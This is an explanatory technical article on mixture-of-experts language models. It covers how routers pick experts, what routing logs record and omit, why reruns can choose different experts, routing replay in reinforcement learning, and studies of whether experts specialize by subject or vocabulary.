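# Mixture-of-experts routing logs as evidence of which experts handled a request

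## How a router picks experts and what a routing log records

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text and runs only part of itself on each word. Many of its layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component, called the router, that chooses a few experts to run for each word or piece of a word. Software can record these choices as the model runs, producing a routing log, which is a list of expert numbers. The log might show that a word went to experts 7 and 90 at layer 12, then to experts 3 and 41 at layer 13. Engineers use these logs when they train models, and researchers use them to study what the experts do.

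A log is also easy to mistake for an explanation. Suppose a model answers a medical question and the same three experts appear throughout the log. Whether this shows that those experts specialize in medicine, or that they produced the answer, depends on what the router computes and how much of the computation the log records.

### From a token to its experts

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that in "The capital of France is" the hidden state at "is" includes information about France. A feed-forward network then processes each token's hidden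 state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model processes the prompt in a stage called prefill and writes the answer in a stage called generation.

A mixture-of-experts layer has n feed-forward networks where an ordinary layer has one. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the output of such a layer in one line:

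y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest router scores

Here x is the token's hidden state, Eᵢ(x) is the vector that expert i computes from it, and gᵢ(x) is the routing weight, which scales expert i's vector before the layer adds the vectors up. The router is usually a single matrix. Multiplying the hidden state by this matrix gives one router score (or logit) per expert. Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores. A softmax then turns these scores into weights that sum to one by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

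In a layer with four experts, k = 2, and router scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0.1 and −1.0, the router picks experts 1 and 2, which have the two highest scores. Raising e to the powers 2.0 and 1.9 gives 7.389 and 6.686, which sum to 14.075, so the routing weights are about 0.525 and 0.475. The layer then computes 0.525·E₁(x) + 0.475·E₂(x) and does not run experts 3 and 4.

*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) uses this order, selection and then softmax, for the open model Mixtral. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) applies the softmax to all the experts first and then selects. On the same four scores, that order would give expert 1 a weight of 0.475 and expert 2 a weight of 0.430, with the remaining 0.095 going to experts that never run. The Switch Transformer needs the softmax first because it keeps only one expert per token. A softmax over a single score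 is always 1, so no training signal would reach the router through it. Both orders choose the same experts, so a log that lists expert numbers is the same either way.

The product gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x) is the expert's contribution, the vector it adds to the token's hidden state. An expert with a weight of 0.525 can contribute almost nothing if the vector it computes for this token is close to zero.

### Why models have experts, and how training spreads the tokens

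Experts let a model grow without a proportional increase in computation. A model with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) generally predicts text better, but in an ordinary network every parameter helps process every token, so a bigger model needs proportionally more computation. Fedus and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter Switch model with an ordinary 0.2-billion-parameter model that uses the same number of arithmetic operations per sequence. After the same number of training steps, the Switch model predicted held-out text better.

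*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 23 mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer has 128 experts of about 10 million parameters each, plus one larger expert of about 20 million that runs on every token. The experts total 29.8 billion parameters, but only six of the 128 in each layer run for a given token, so each token uses only 1.8 billion parameters, including those of the larger experts. This saves computation but not memory, because the machine must hold all the experts even though it uses few of them at a time, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out.

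Without a balancing mechanism, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and become more useful, so they receive even more tokens, while others are little used. Operators commonly place different experts on different processors, so one popular expert can also delay the rest. Fedus and colleagues gave each expert a fixed capacity per batch. When an expert was full, further tokens sent to it skipped the layer and passed on unchanged, which typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

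Load balancing is the training pressure that keeps the traffic even. The version in *Switch Transformers* adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

penalty = α · N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average router probability for expert i, and α is a small constant that the paper sets to 0.01. If all N experts share the tokens and probability equally, the sum of fᵢ · Pᵢ is 1/N and the penalty is α. If one expert gets all the tokens and probability, the sum is 1 and the penalty is α · N. With 128 experts, the penalty is 0.01 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so it strongly discourages the router from favouring a few experts.

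Newer models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, do most of the balancing differently. Each expert has a bias, a number that training raises when the expert receives too few tokens and lowers when it receives too many. The router adds this bias to the expert's score before selecting. MoE Competition's *DeepSeek MoE Routing Algorithm*, a developers' guide, explains that the bias affects which experts are selected, while the routing weights still come from the original scores. Suppose the last place is between two experts with scores of 0.50 and 0.49, and the bias adds 0.02 to the lower score. The lower-scoring expert then gets the token because of the balancing rule, not because of anything in the text. The log records the selected expert's ID number but not the bias.

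So some of the choices in a routing log reflect load balancing. The proportion will differ between models and has to be measured, but anyone interpreting an expert's appearance in a log has to allow for the possibility that the router picked it to even out the load.

### Shared experts

The 20-million-parameter expert in the example above is a shared expert, which processes every token, so the router never chooses it. The layer adds its output to the weighted sum of the outputs from the chosen, or routed, experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the reasoning for shared experts to DeepSeekMoE, an earlier DeepSeek design. Every token needs some common knowledge, and without a shared expert, many routed experts would each have to learn it separately. A shared expert learns that common knowledge so that the routed experts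 can learn different things.

Designers disagree about whether to include a shared expert. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with 128 routed experts, reports that one shared expert improved performance at the same speed in the developers' tests. According to the survey, however, Alibaba dropped the shared expert from Qwen3-235B-A22B and relied on balancing over large batches to let common abilities settle among the routed experts. The choice affects how useful a log is, because a log of router decisions cannot show the part of the expert computation done by a shared expert.

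### From one expert per token to six out of 384

The number and size of experts have changed a lot in five years. The largest Switch model by parameter count, Switch-C, sends each token to one of 2,048 experts. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, each a full-sized feed-forward network, and uses two for each token. Designers have since moved to many small experts. *Tying the Loop* lists 128 per layer in Qwen3, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi-K2. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 512 and picks ten. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents DeepSeek's recent flagship, a good modern comparison for Switch and Mixtral.

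| | Switch-C (2021) | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 15 | 32 | 61 |
| Routed experts per layer | 2,048 | 8 | 384 |
| Chosen per token | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Shared experts per layer | none | none | 1 |
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 47 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | not stated | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Possible selections per layer | 2,048 | 28 | about 4.3 trillion |

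The last row counts the possible combinations of experts. Choosing two experts out of eight gives 28 possible pairs. If Mixtral's router chose pairs at random, two unrelated tokens would get the same pair at a given layer once in 28 times, so a match at one layer means very little. Choosing six out of 384, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, gives about 4.3 trillion possible sets. Real routers are far from random, so the true chance of a match is much higher than one in 4.3 trillion. Still, when two tokens share all six experts at a layer, something about the tokens or their contexts is very probably responsible, though it is harder to tell what.

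In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a fixed function (a hash) maps the token's number in the vocabulary to a set of experts, without using the hidden state. The word "bank" therefore goes to the same experts in those layers whether the text is about rivers or money, and the log entries for those layers carry no information about context. Someone who didn't know this and averaged a log over all 61 layers would include three layers that reflect only vocabulary lookup.

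### What is in the array

vLLM is a widely used open-source engine, a program that runs a language model and serves its answers. A person who starts its server with a particular option switched on gets a routing log along with each answer. vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay*, the documentation for one version of the feature, describes the log as an array of whole numbers with three axes: token, layer and rank, where rank means the place among the k chosen experts. A model with 40 mixture-of-experts layers that chooses 22 experts per token, given a prompt of 100 tokens, returns an array of 100 × 40 × 22 for the prompt and a second array for the text it generates. Each value is one expert's number. If the entry for token 5, layer 20, rank 1 is 17, then the router at layer 20 sent the fifth token to expert 17, among others.

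vLLM's *Routed Experts E2E*, a test script for the feature, joins prompt and answer into one array and has a default set-up small enough to work through by hand. It sends short prompts to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open Qwen model, and lets it write up to 50 tokens. One of the prompts is "The capital of France is". Count that as five tokens, one per word, and suppose the model writes all 50. The array then has 5 + 50 − 1 = 54 rows. The missing row belongs to the last token, which the model has written but never read back in, so no router has seen it. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the model's other dimensions: 48 layers, with 8 experts chosen from 128 in each.

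54 tokens × 48 layers × 8 experts = 20,736 expert numbers

vLLM stores each number in one byte if a layer has no more than 256 experts, and in two bytes otherwise. The whole log of this request therefore takes up about 20 kilobytes. Producing it is cheap as well: the documentation puts the loss of speed at about 2% on the configurations that the developers tried. Gaps do occur. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* documentation notes that vLLM in rare cases returns fewer entries than expected, and NVIDIA's training software fills each missing place with −1, which is no expert's number.

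The feature exists for reinforcement learning, in which one program runs the model to write answers and a second adjusts the model's parameters according to how good the answers were. If the two programs route the same text to different experts, the training goes wrong. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed recording the routing in the first program and replaying it in the second. The log records only which experts were used because the second program already has the model's parameters and can compute everything else.

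### What is missing from it

The array leaves out much of what a reader would need to understand why a model gave an answer.

The log omits the routing weights. In vLLM's code, one function returns the chosen experts' numbers and their weights together, but the recording step copies only the numbers. In the four-expert example, the log would contain experts 1 and 2. It would contain the same two numbers if the second score had been 0.2 instead of 1.9, even though the weights would then have been about 0.858 and 0.142 instead of almost even.

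The array also omits the scores of unselected experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 120 of these experts for every token at every layer. If expert 3 in the example had scored 1.89, it would have missed selection by 0.01, but the log would be the same as if it had scored far lower, even though the two scores would imply very different things about what the router responds to.

A routing log does not record the experts' outputs. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an expert's output for one token is a vector of 7,168 numbers. For each such output, the log holds only a single whole number identifying the expert that produced it.

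The log doesn't record attention either. In "The capital of France is", attention carries the information about France to the position where the model must produce "Paris", and the experts at that position work on what attention delivers. The log lists those experts but not how the information reached them. Shared experts are also absent, because they are always active and take no part in routing, so there is no decision to record. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) gives this reason when explaining its own data.

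These last two omissions are large, and the parameter counts in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* let us calculate how large they are for that model. About 3.31 billion parameters are active for each token, excluding the table that turns input tokens into vectors. The six routed experts per layer, over 23 layers, account for about 1.38 billion of them, so even a perfect log identifies networks that hold only about 42% of the active parameters. The other 58% (attention and related layers, shared experts, the routers and the final conversion into words) runs the same way whichever experts the router chooses, and the log records none of it. Parameter share is a crude measure of influence, but it gives a sense of how much of the model the log leaves out.

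### Who can get a log

Anyone who can run a model can log its routing. The developers of Mixtral, DeepSeek-V4 and many Qwen models have published the parameters for download. The user also needs a sufficiently recent engine and enough memory to hold all the experts. Swift's *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, the manual of a training toolkit, specifies vLLM 0.14.0 or later. One GPU can be enough for a mid-sized model. The study of routing in code generation ran the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on one data-centre GPU, using SGLang, another engine with an equivalent logging option. Someone with the parameters can also run the text again and record the weights, scores and outputs that the log omits, though Ma and colleagues found that repeated runs under identical conditions can select different experts.

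Ordinary users of a closed model can't do any of this. Only whoever starts the server can set the option, and customers who use the model through a website or an API receive only text. If the model has experts, the company that operates it could keep routing logs. An outsider would have to get the logs from the company, and would also need the model's parameters to check them.

### Four things a log might be asked to prove

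*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes expert specialization as controversial. Some researchers have found that routers select certain experts more often for certain subjects. Others attribute routing mostly to token identity or syntax, and doubt that routing patterns are good evidence of what an expert does. Zhou and colleagues combine an expert's routing weight with the strength of its internal activity, because neither can be determined from the expert's selection alone.

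Part of the disagreement comes from treating several different claims as one. Suppose the log of the request about France lists expert 17 at layer 20 for the token "France" (the expert number is invented), and the model answers "Paris". Someone might cite that entry as evidence for any of the following claims.

1. *These experts ran.* Expert 17 at layer 20 processed the token "France" during this request. This is a claim about an event in a computer, and it is the one a log is built to record. It can still fail if the log has gaps, or if the log comes from a second run of the same text and not from the run that produced the answer.

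2. *They were chosen because of feature F.* The router picked expert 17 because the token names a country, say. The log has the choice and no reason for it. "France" is also a capitalised word, a noun, a token that follows "of", and one particular entry in the vocabulary, and any of these might have raised expert 17's score. So might a balancing bias. To separate them, somebody has to vary one property while holding the others still, or examine what the router's matrix responds to.

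3. *They shaped the output.* Expert 17's contribution made some difference to the probabilities from which the model drew its answer. This depends on the routing weight and the expert's output vector, both missing from the log, and on what the later layers did with the result. An expert may run on every token of a request and leave the probabilities almost where they were.

4. *The output arose because of them.* The model answered "Paris" because expert 17 ran, and would have answered something else without it. This asks for more than influence. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.93 with expert 17 and 0.90 without it, the expert shaped the output, and yet the most likely answer is "Paris" either way. Supporting the claim takes an experiment in which somebody removes the expert or swaps it for another and runs the model again. Even then the result needs care, because the experts in later layers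 receive a changed hidden state, and their routers may choose differently.

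## Whether the log matches what actually ran

The claim that expert 17 at layer 20 processed the token "France" is the easiest of the four to support, provided that the log comes from the run that produced the answer. vLLM captures such a log by copying the expert numbers just after the router selects them. Often, though, recording was off, and an investigator has to reconstruct the routes by feeding the prompt and the finished answer through the same model again and noting which experts the routers choose. This second run often selects different experts, even though the parameters and the text are the same.

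### How a rounding error swaps an expert

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on its order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes expert A's router score by adding 1.00 and five terms of 0.004. If it starts from 1.00, each addition gives 1.004, which it rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the small terms first, it gets 0.020 and then a final score of 1.02. An expert B with a score of 1.01 would rank above expert A only in the first case.

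Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format slightly less precise than three significant digits. Engines usually do additions in a more precise format and round afterwards, so real errors tend to be smaller than in this example, but they can still accumulate because a model adds thousands of terms in each of dozens of layers.

In an ordinary network, a small error in a layer's input produces a small error in its output, but top-k selection can turn it into a large one. Suppose k = 2, another expert ranks first with a score of 1.50, and A and B are nearly tied for second. Whichever of the two is selected gets a routing weight of about 0.38, so a change in the order of an addition can move 38% of the layer's weight from one expert to the other.

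These swaps affect the lowest-scoring of the selected experts. If the weights come from a softmax over the selected scores, and no balancing bias affects the selection, that expert's weight can't exceed 1/k, where k is the number of experts selected per token. The limit is 1/2 in Mixtral and 1/8 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In a model that picks one expert per token, a swap replaces the entire routed output.

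In *IsoMoE*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced rounding-sized differences into 87 of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 15.8% of routing decisions then selected a different expert. Most of these changes occurred where the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts had almost equal probabilities. Running the router itself at higher precision lowered the figure only to 13.5%, presumably because the hidden states that reached it had already changed.

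### Why two runs round differently

A GPU runs each operation using a small program called a kernel. Engines have several kernels for the same operation, and these may add the same numbers in different orders. The choice of kernel can depend on the hardware, the number format and the batch, the group of requests the engine processes together. According to a Thinking Machines Lab analysis quoted by Willison (2025), nearly all hosted models give varying answers mainly because server load varies, which changes the batch size.

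*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) isolates the effect of batching on Qwen3-4B, a model without experts. Across 225 questions, processing sequences in batches of eight instead of one at a time changed the scores of the answer options by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75. Rerunning 11 of the questions with the same batch shape gave identical scores. So the arithmetic isn't random, and someone who recreated the batch, kernels and hardware could in principle recreate the routes. On a public service, they would need to know what else the server was processing at the time.

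Numerical precision also affects how much a model's token probabilities vary with batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when the batch size changed, the probability of the most likely token fluctuated by 0.0033 in bfloat16 and 0.0007 in FP16, another 16-bit format that keeps more digits. These figures are for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with two GPUs.

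The amount of free GPU memory can change a model's answers. The engine llama.cpp can split a model's experts between the GPU and the CPU, which round numbers differently. When Gu and colleagues moved the experts of 12 layers to the GPU, only 5 of 56 answers to mathematics problems stayed the same. Restarting the engine with the same placement reproduced all 56. In another test, an idle program took up 4 GiB of GPU memory, so llama.cpp placed fewer experts on the GPU. Although the command was the same, only 3 of 16 answers were unchanged over the first 2,048 tokens.

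Engineers can remove much of this variation with kernels that always add in the same order, whatever the batch, but these roughly halve the speed, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). Gu and colleagues instead wrote a GPU kernel that reproduces the processor's arithmetic bit for bit. Their outputs no longer depend on where the experts run, as long as the hardware, software and batch stay the same.

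Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, gives reasons to distrust checking a reconstruction by rerunning the request and comparing the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picks six experts per token, and their contributions can be added in 720 orders. Zhu froze the experts, their weights and their outputs at one layer and changed only how the model added the contributions. Under one rounding scheme, the 720 orders gave 360 distinct cases, because swapping the first two terms changes nothing. For a Chinese prompt about a phone call from a friend, 202 of these cases led to a continuation about layoffs, 113 to one about hiring and 45 to something else.

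Zhu also points out that runs can take different routes and still emit the same tokens, so a second run that reproduces the answer word for word may have used different experts. These experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. When Zhu used the rounding scheme that matched the model's native arithmetic, changing the order did not alter a route in any of 192 test runs.

### How often two engines disagree

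Ma and colleagues compared captured routes with reconstructed ones. They used SGLang to run Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 mathematics problems, which produced about 20 million tokens, and saved the routing of both prompts and answers. To reconstruct the routes, they passed the same text through Megatron, a widely used training engine.

About 10% of the router decisions differed in at least one of the eight experts selected, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. The average token had a different selection at about six of the model's 48 routers.

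How much this matters depends on how the log is used. If a differing decision usually swaps one expert out of eight, only a little over 1% of the expert numbers change, and a count over millions of tokens would barely change. But anyone who used the reconstruction to identify a single token's complete expert path would be wrong 94% of the time. The log of the request about France, with 54 tokens and 48 layers, contains 2,592 router decisions. At Ma and colleagues' rate, a reconstruction would get about 260 of them wrong.

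The errors also seem to cluster, with some tokens unaffected and others routed differently at many layers. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of differing, 99.4% of tokens would have at least one difference, but only 94% do. Clustering is plausible because swapping one expert changes the hidden state that every later router receives.

The 10% figure comes from one model, two engines and one kind of text, and a different set-up could give a very different number. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* describes a model in which changing the batch perturbed about 55% of generation steps at one sequence length and none at another. A disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and sequence length used to measure it.

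### Replaying the recorded choices

Ma and colleagues wanted to stop reinforcement learning from collapsing. The training engine adjusts the model on the assumption that it assigns the same probabilities to the answer's tokens as the engine that wrote them. To measure the disagreement, they estimated the KL divergence, a quantity that is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Their estimate averages the following over all the answer's tokens, where r is the training engine's probability for a token divided by the other engine's:

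r − 1 − ln r

If the two engines agree on a token's probability, r is 1 and the term is 0. If they give it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, r is 1.25 and the term is about 0.027. The average was 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts.

Their remedy, rollout routing replay, makes the training engine run the experts in the captured log instead of making its own top-k selection. The engine still computes its own router scores and applies the softmax to the scores of the logged experts, so training can still adjust the router. For example, the log might list experts 1 and 2, while the training engine's scores for experts 1 to 4 are 2.0, 1.89, 1.90 and −1.0. The engine would select experts 1 and 3 on its own, but replay makes it run 1 and 2, with weights of about 0.53 and 0.47.

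Replay cut the KL divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075. That removes nearly nine-tenths of the excess over the ordinary model, although the two models differ in more than their experts, so the fraction is only a rough guide. Since replay changes nothing directly except which experts run, the result is good evidence that mismatched experts caused most of the extra disagreement. Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement on three further models:

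| Model | KL divergence, in thousandths: without replay | with replay | Tokens per million whose probabilities differ more than twofold: without replay | with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.37 | 0.70 | 254 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4.06 | 1.17 | 2,250 | 216 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.03 | 0.50 | 98 | 1 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0.37 | 0.19 | 17 | 0.7 |

In the main experiments, three of the four training runs without replay that made one update per batch of answers collapsed within 105 steps, while none of the four with replay collapsed within 180 steps.

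Some disagreement remains after replay. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that replay fixes the set of experts, but that the hidden states, the router scores and the later layers' results may still differ from the original run. An investigator who uses a captured log to recompute the missing weights and outputs will therefore run the right experts but get only approximately the right contributions.

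### What training systems did with recorded routes in 2026

Several teams adopted replay. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) call it the most important mixture-of-experts-specific change for keeping their reinforcement learning stable. Their model routes to one of 16 experts, so every swap replaces the whole routed output. They reduced the KL divergence to 0.00013 by combining replay with higher precision for selected operations.

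*Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a more modest benefit from replay. Replay reduced the mismatch in probabilities by about 38% in two training systems, but rewards followed the same course with and without it. Replay also lengthened each training step by 1.9% in the paper's own system and by 32% in the other.

RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) makes replay optional. Its routing log for a 32,000-token text takes up about 60 megabytes in a model with 60 layers and eight experts per token. RadixArk turned replay off in its main demonstration, which trained the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. In that kind of training, the model changes while it is still generating answers, and RadixArk warns that replay may then do little because mismatches have many other causes.

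A recorded route can also go out of date. *PR2* (2026) notes that replaying old routes may keep training from reaching experts that the updated router would now choose. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection and uses the log differently. It lets the training engine choose its own experts, compares those choices with the recorded ones, and discards the 8% of answers with the largest differences. This filtering, combined with a correction for mismatched probabilities, beat replay by an average of 4.5 points on two sets of competition problems when the model changed while answers were being written. The measure compares how often each expert appears in a whole answer, so it misses two swaps in opposite directions because they cancel out.

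Jin and colleagues also show why nobody can infer the route from the model's probabilities. If two experts compute the same vector for a token and receive the same weight, swapping them leaves every probability unchanged.

In some training runs, rerunning the text wouldn't recover the route even if the arithmetic were exact. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that deliberately sends tokens to experts outside the usual selection. Ordinary top-k routing may produce a different set of experts on the rerun, so the method depends on the recorded route.

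### When a captured log misleads

A captured log avoids the rounding problem, but it can still give a false picture of which experts processed which tokens.

One cause is the limited capacity of the experts in the Switch Transformer. Its developers set the limit as follows:

capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

With 64 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 64 ÷ 8 × 1.25 = 10 places. The layer has 80 places in total, but the spare ones may be in experts that the tokens didn't choose. If 14 tokens choose expert 3, it processes ten of them and the other four pass through the layer unchanged. A log that copies the router's choices would list expert 3 for all 14 tokens, including the four it never processed.

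*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether a provider ran the model it promised, notes that the experts a token uses can depend on which other requests the server is processing. Capacity limits can cause this, because an expert that was full during the original request might have room when an investigator runs the text alone.

In expert-choice routing, which Google researchers introduced in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (2022), each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it, whereas in top-k selection each token picks its experts. If 64 tokens are to have two experts each on average, each of 8 experts takes 64 × 2 ÷ 8 = 16 tokens. The load is always even, but one token may get four experts and another none. A token that ranks sixteenth for expert 3 is selected, but it would lose its place if a higher-scoring token joined the batch, even though the token itself hadn't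 changed. A log can record such a selection correctly, but explaining it requires the scores of all the other tokens in the batch.

Expert numbers can be ambiguous too, because operators often keep several copies of a busy expert on different processors. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* distinguishes logical experts, which the router chooses, from physical experts, which are the copies. The copies have identical weights, and the engine picks whichever one helps even out the load. If logical expert 17 has copies numbered 17 and 256, a log of physical numbers would make one busy expert look like two moderately busy ones. The numbering can also change when the operator rearranges the copies, so physical number 40 may refer to different experts on different days.

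Some software keeps both the physical and the logical number of each selected expert. Modular's documentation for the routing function *single_group_router_eplb* lists them as separate outputs. According to LMSYS, SGLang can save time by treating the shared expert as one more entry in each token's list of selected experts. If the recording step copies that longer list, the shared expert appears in every row, and a reader could mistake it for an expert the router strongly prefers.

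With caching, the experts that processed part of a request's text may have run only for an earlier request. When many requests start with the same text, such as a chatbot's standing instructions, an engine can process that text once and reuse the stored attention data. The routers don't run again for those tokens, so vLLM's log holds −1 at the cached positions. This can affect much of the text. In the demonstration of *Miles v0.1*, where a model worked through tasks over many turns, the engine found 96% of the reusable text in its cache.

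Ma and colleagues store the routes alongside the attention data so that a later request can retrieve them. Those entries correctly identify the experts whose outputs the answer relied on, although those experts ran during an earlier request. Rerunning the prompt to fill gaps in the log would give routes from a computation that played no part in the answer.

A token can have two routes when the system updates the model partway through an answer, as may happen during reinforcement learning. The engine then usually reprocesses the text written so far with the new parameters before it continues, so the rest of the answer builds on different routes from the ones used to write that text. Ma and colleagues show that no single log of the earlier text's routes is right for both parts of the answer.

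If vLLM interrupts a request to make room for others and resumes it later, it discards the routes collected so far and returns no log or explanation. Some engines speed up generation by drafting several tokens ahead and discarding those that the model rejects. Experts process the rejected tokens too, but vLLM removes them from the log so that the log matches the finished text.

It is easy to read the wrong row of a complete log, because the row for a token lists the experts that processed that token to predict the next one. In "The capital of France is", the experts that helped predict "Paris" are in the row for "is". The row for "Paris" lists the experts that helped predict the token after it. If the model stopped at "Paris", the log has no row for "Paris".

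## Counting which tokens each expert receives

Even a correct log of the request about France identifies experts only by number. To find out what expert 17 does, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the tokens that expert 17 processed, and look for what they have in common. Some researchers found experts that specialize in punctuation and verbs but none that specialize in subjects such as biology, while others found experts that process nearly all scientific text.

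Any such count should be compared with the share expected by chance. A router that chose k of n experts at random would send each expert about k/n of the tokens. That share is 25% in Mixtral, which picks two of eight experts, and 12.5% in OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners that picks eight of 64. An expert that receives 30% of all biology tokens is therefore slightly above chance in Mixtral but more than twice as high as chance in OLMoE.

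### Punctuation, verbs and names

To spread tokens evenly across experts, the Switch Transformer uses a balancing penalty that needs only the total number of tokens each expert receives. All three of its developers later worked on a successor, described in *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022). That team passed a batch of text through a model with 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and inspected by hand which tokens each expert received.

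During training, the model's encoder reads text in which numbered markers replace some of the words, and its decoder writes the missing words. In every encoder layer, at least one expert specialized in these markers. Others received mostly punctuation, proper names, numbers, or words for colour and position. One expert's tokens included "died", "falling", "identified", "fell" and "closed". Zoph and colleagues chose these examples from among many experts with no clear pattern, so specialized experts exist but may not be typical.

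The decoder showed almost nothing of the kind. To compare the two halves, Zoph and colleagues calculated the entropy of the gap markers' routing:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the markers that expert i receives. An even spread over m experts gives an entropy of ln m, or about 3.5 for all 32. The encoder's six layers had entropies between 1.2 and 2.2, equivalent to an even spread over roughly three to nine experts. Every decoder layer had an entropy of 3.4, equivalent to about 30 experts. The team hypothesizes that the decoder's experts had less to divide among themselves, because load balancing there worked on groups of 456 tokens, against 2,048 in the encoder, and gap markers made up more of each group.

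In a second model, trained on many languages, the researchers expected that experts might specialize by language, but they found no sign of it. One expert received both "for" and the French "pour", and English, French, Japanese and Chinese tokens all went through the same experts.

### Mixtral's experts and the Pile

To test whether Mixtral's experts specialize by subject, Jiang and colleagues compared how tokens from each source in the Pile, a text collection, were spread over the eight experts at the first layer, layer 15 and the last layer. Scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers gave very similar distributions at all three layers. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and only slightly.

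The router assigned particular tokens more consistently. It often sent the several tokens of the word "self" in Python code to a single expert, and it did the same with "Question" in English. It always sent the indentation tokens in code to the same experts, particularly at the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the router responds to syntax more than to subject.

They also counted how often a token and the next one shared an expert. The ranges below cover eight sources of text.

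| | Same first choice | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| Layer 15 | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| Last layer | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | about 46% |

The first chance figure is 1/8, and the second is about 46%. If a token has used two of the eight experts, the next token's first expert differs from both with probability 6/8. If it does, the second expert also differs from both with probability 5/7, so the chance that the tokens share at least one expert is 1 − (6/8 × 5/7).

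These baselines assume that all experts are equally popular. Uneven popularity would produce more repeats by chance, but the effect is small. If one expert were the first choice for 25% of tokens and the other seven shared the rest equally, the chance of a repeat would rise only from 12.5% to 14.3%. For the chance of a repeat to reach 25%, one expert would have to be the first choice for about 46% of tokens, and Mixtral's traffic is much more even than that. So at layer 15, something that neighbouring tokens have in common affects the routing. It could be the subject, the sentence structure, or the fact that both tokens belong to one word.

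### Routing by vocabulary

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained the family of open models they studied in *OpenMoE*. The larger models have 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and send each token to two of them, so by chance an expert would receive 6.25% of tokens. When the team sorted tokens by source, each source's tokens were spread almost evenly across the experts, except that expert 21 received slightly more code and expert 10 slightly more text from books. The distribution was also similar for four programming languages.

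Sorting by vocabulary entry gave very different results. The token "ed" went to the same few experts in almost any context, whether it ended "preferred" or "led". So did "an", whether it was a word or the start of "another". Similar tokens also shared experts. The most frequent tokens at expert 30 included "have", "has" and "had", and those at expert 31 included "can", "will" and "would".

Copies of the model saved during training all sent these tokens to nearly the same experts, even though the developers had meanwhile cut the share of code in the training data from 52% to 20% and changed the training task. Xue and colleagues suggest that once an expert has learned to process a token, sending that token to one that hasn't produces larger errors, so training pushes the token back to the first expert.

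*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) measured the same tendency more precisely. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of the router's choices already matched those of the finished model, against 12.5% by chance, and after 40% of training, up to about 80% did. Routing therefore settles early in OLMoE too, but a fair number of choices still change late in training.

### How an expert for "=" comes to look like an expert for code

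Xue and colleagues use vocabulary to explain why Expert 21 appears to be a code expert. Most of its surplus tokens came from code and mathematics, and the tokens it received most often included "=" and the newline, which are common in both.

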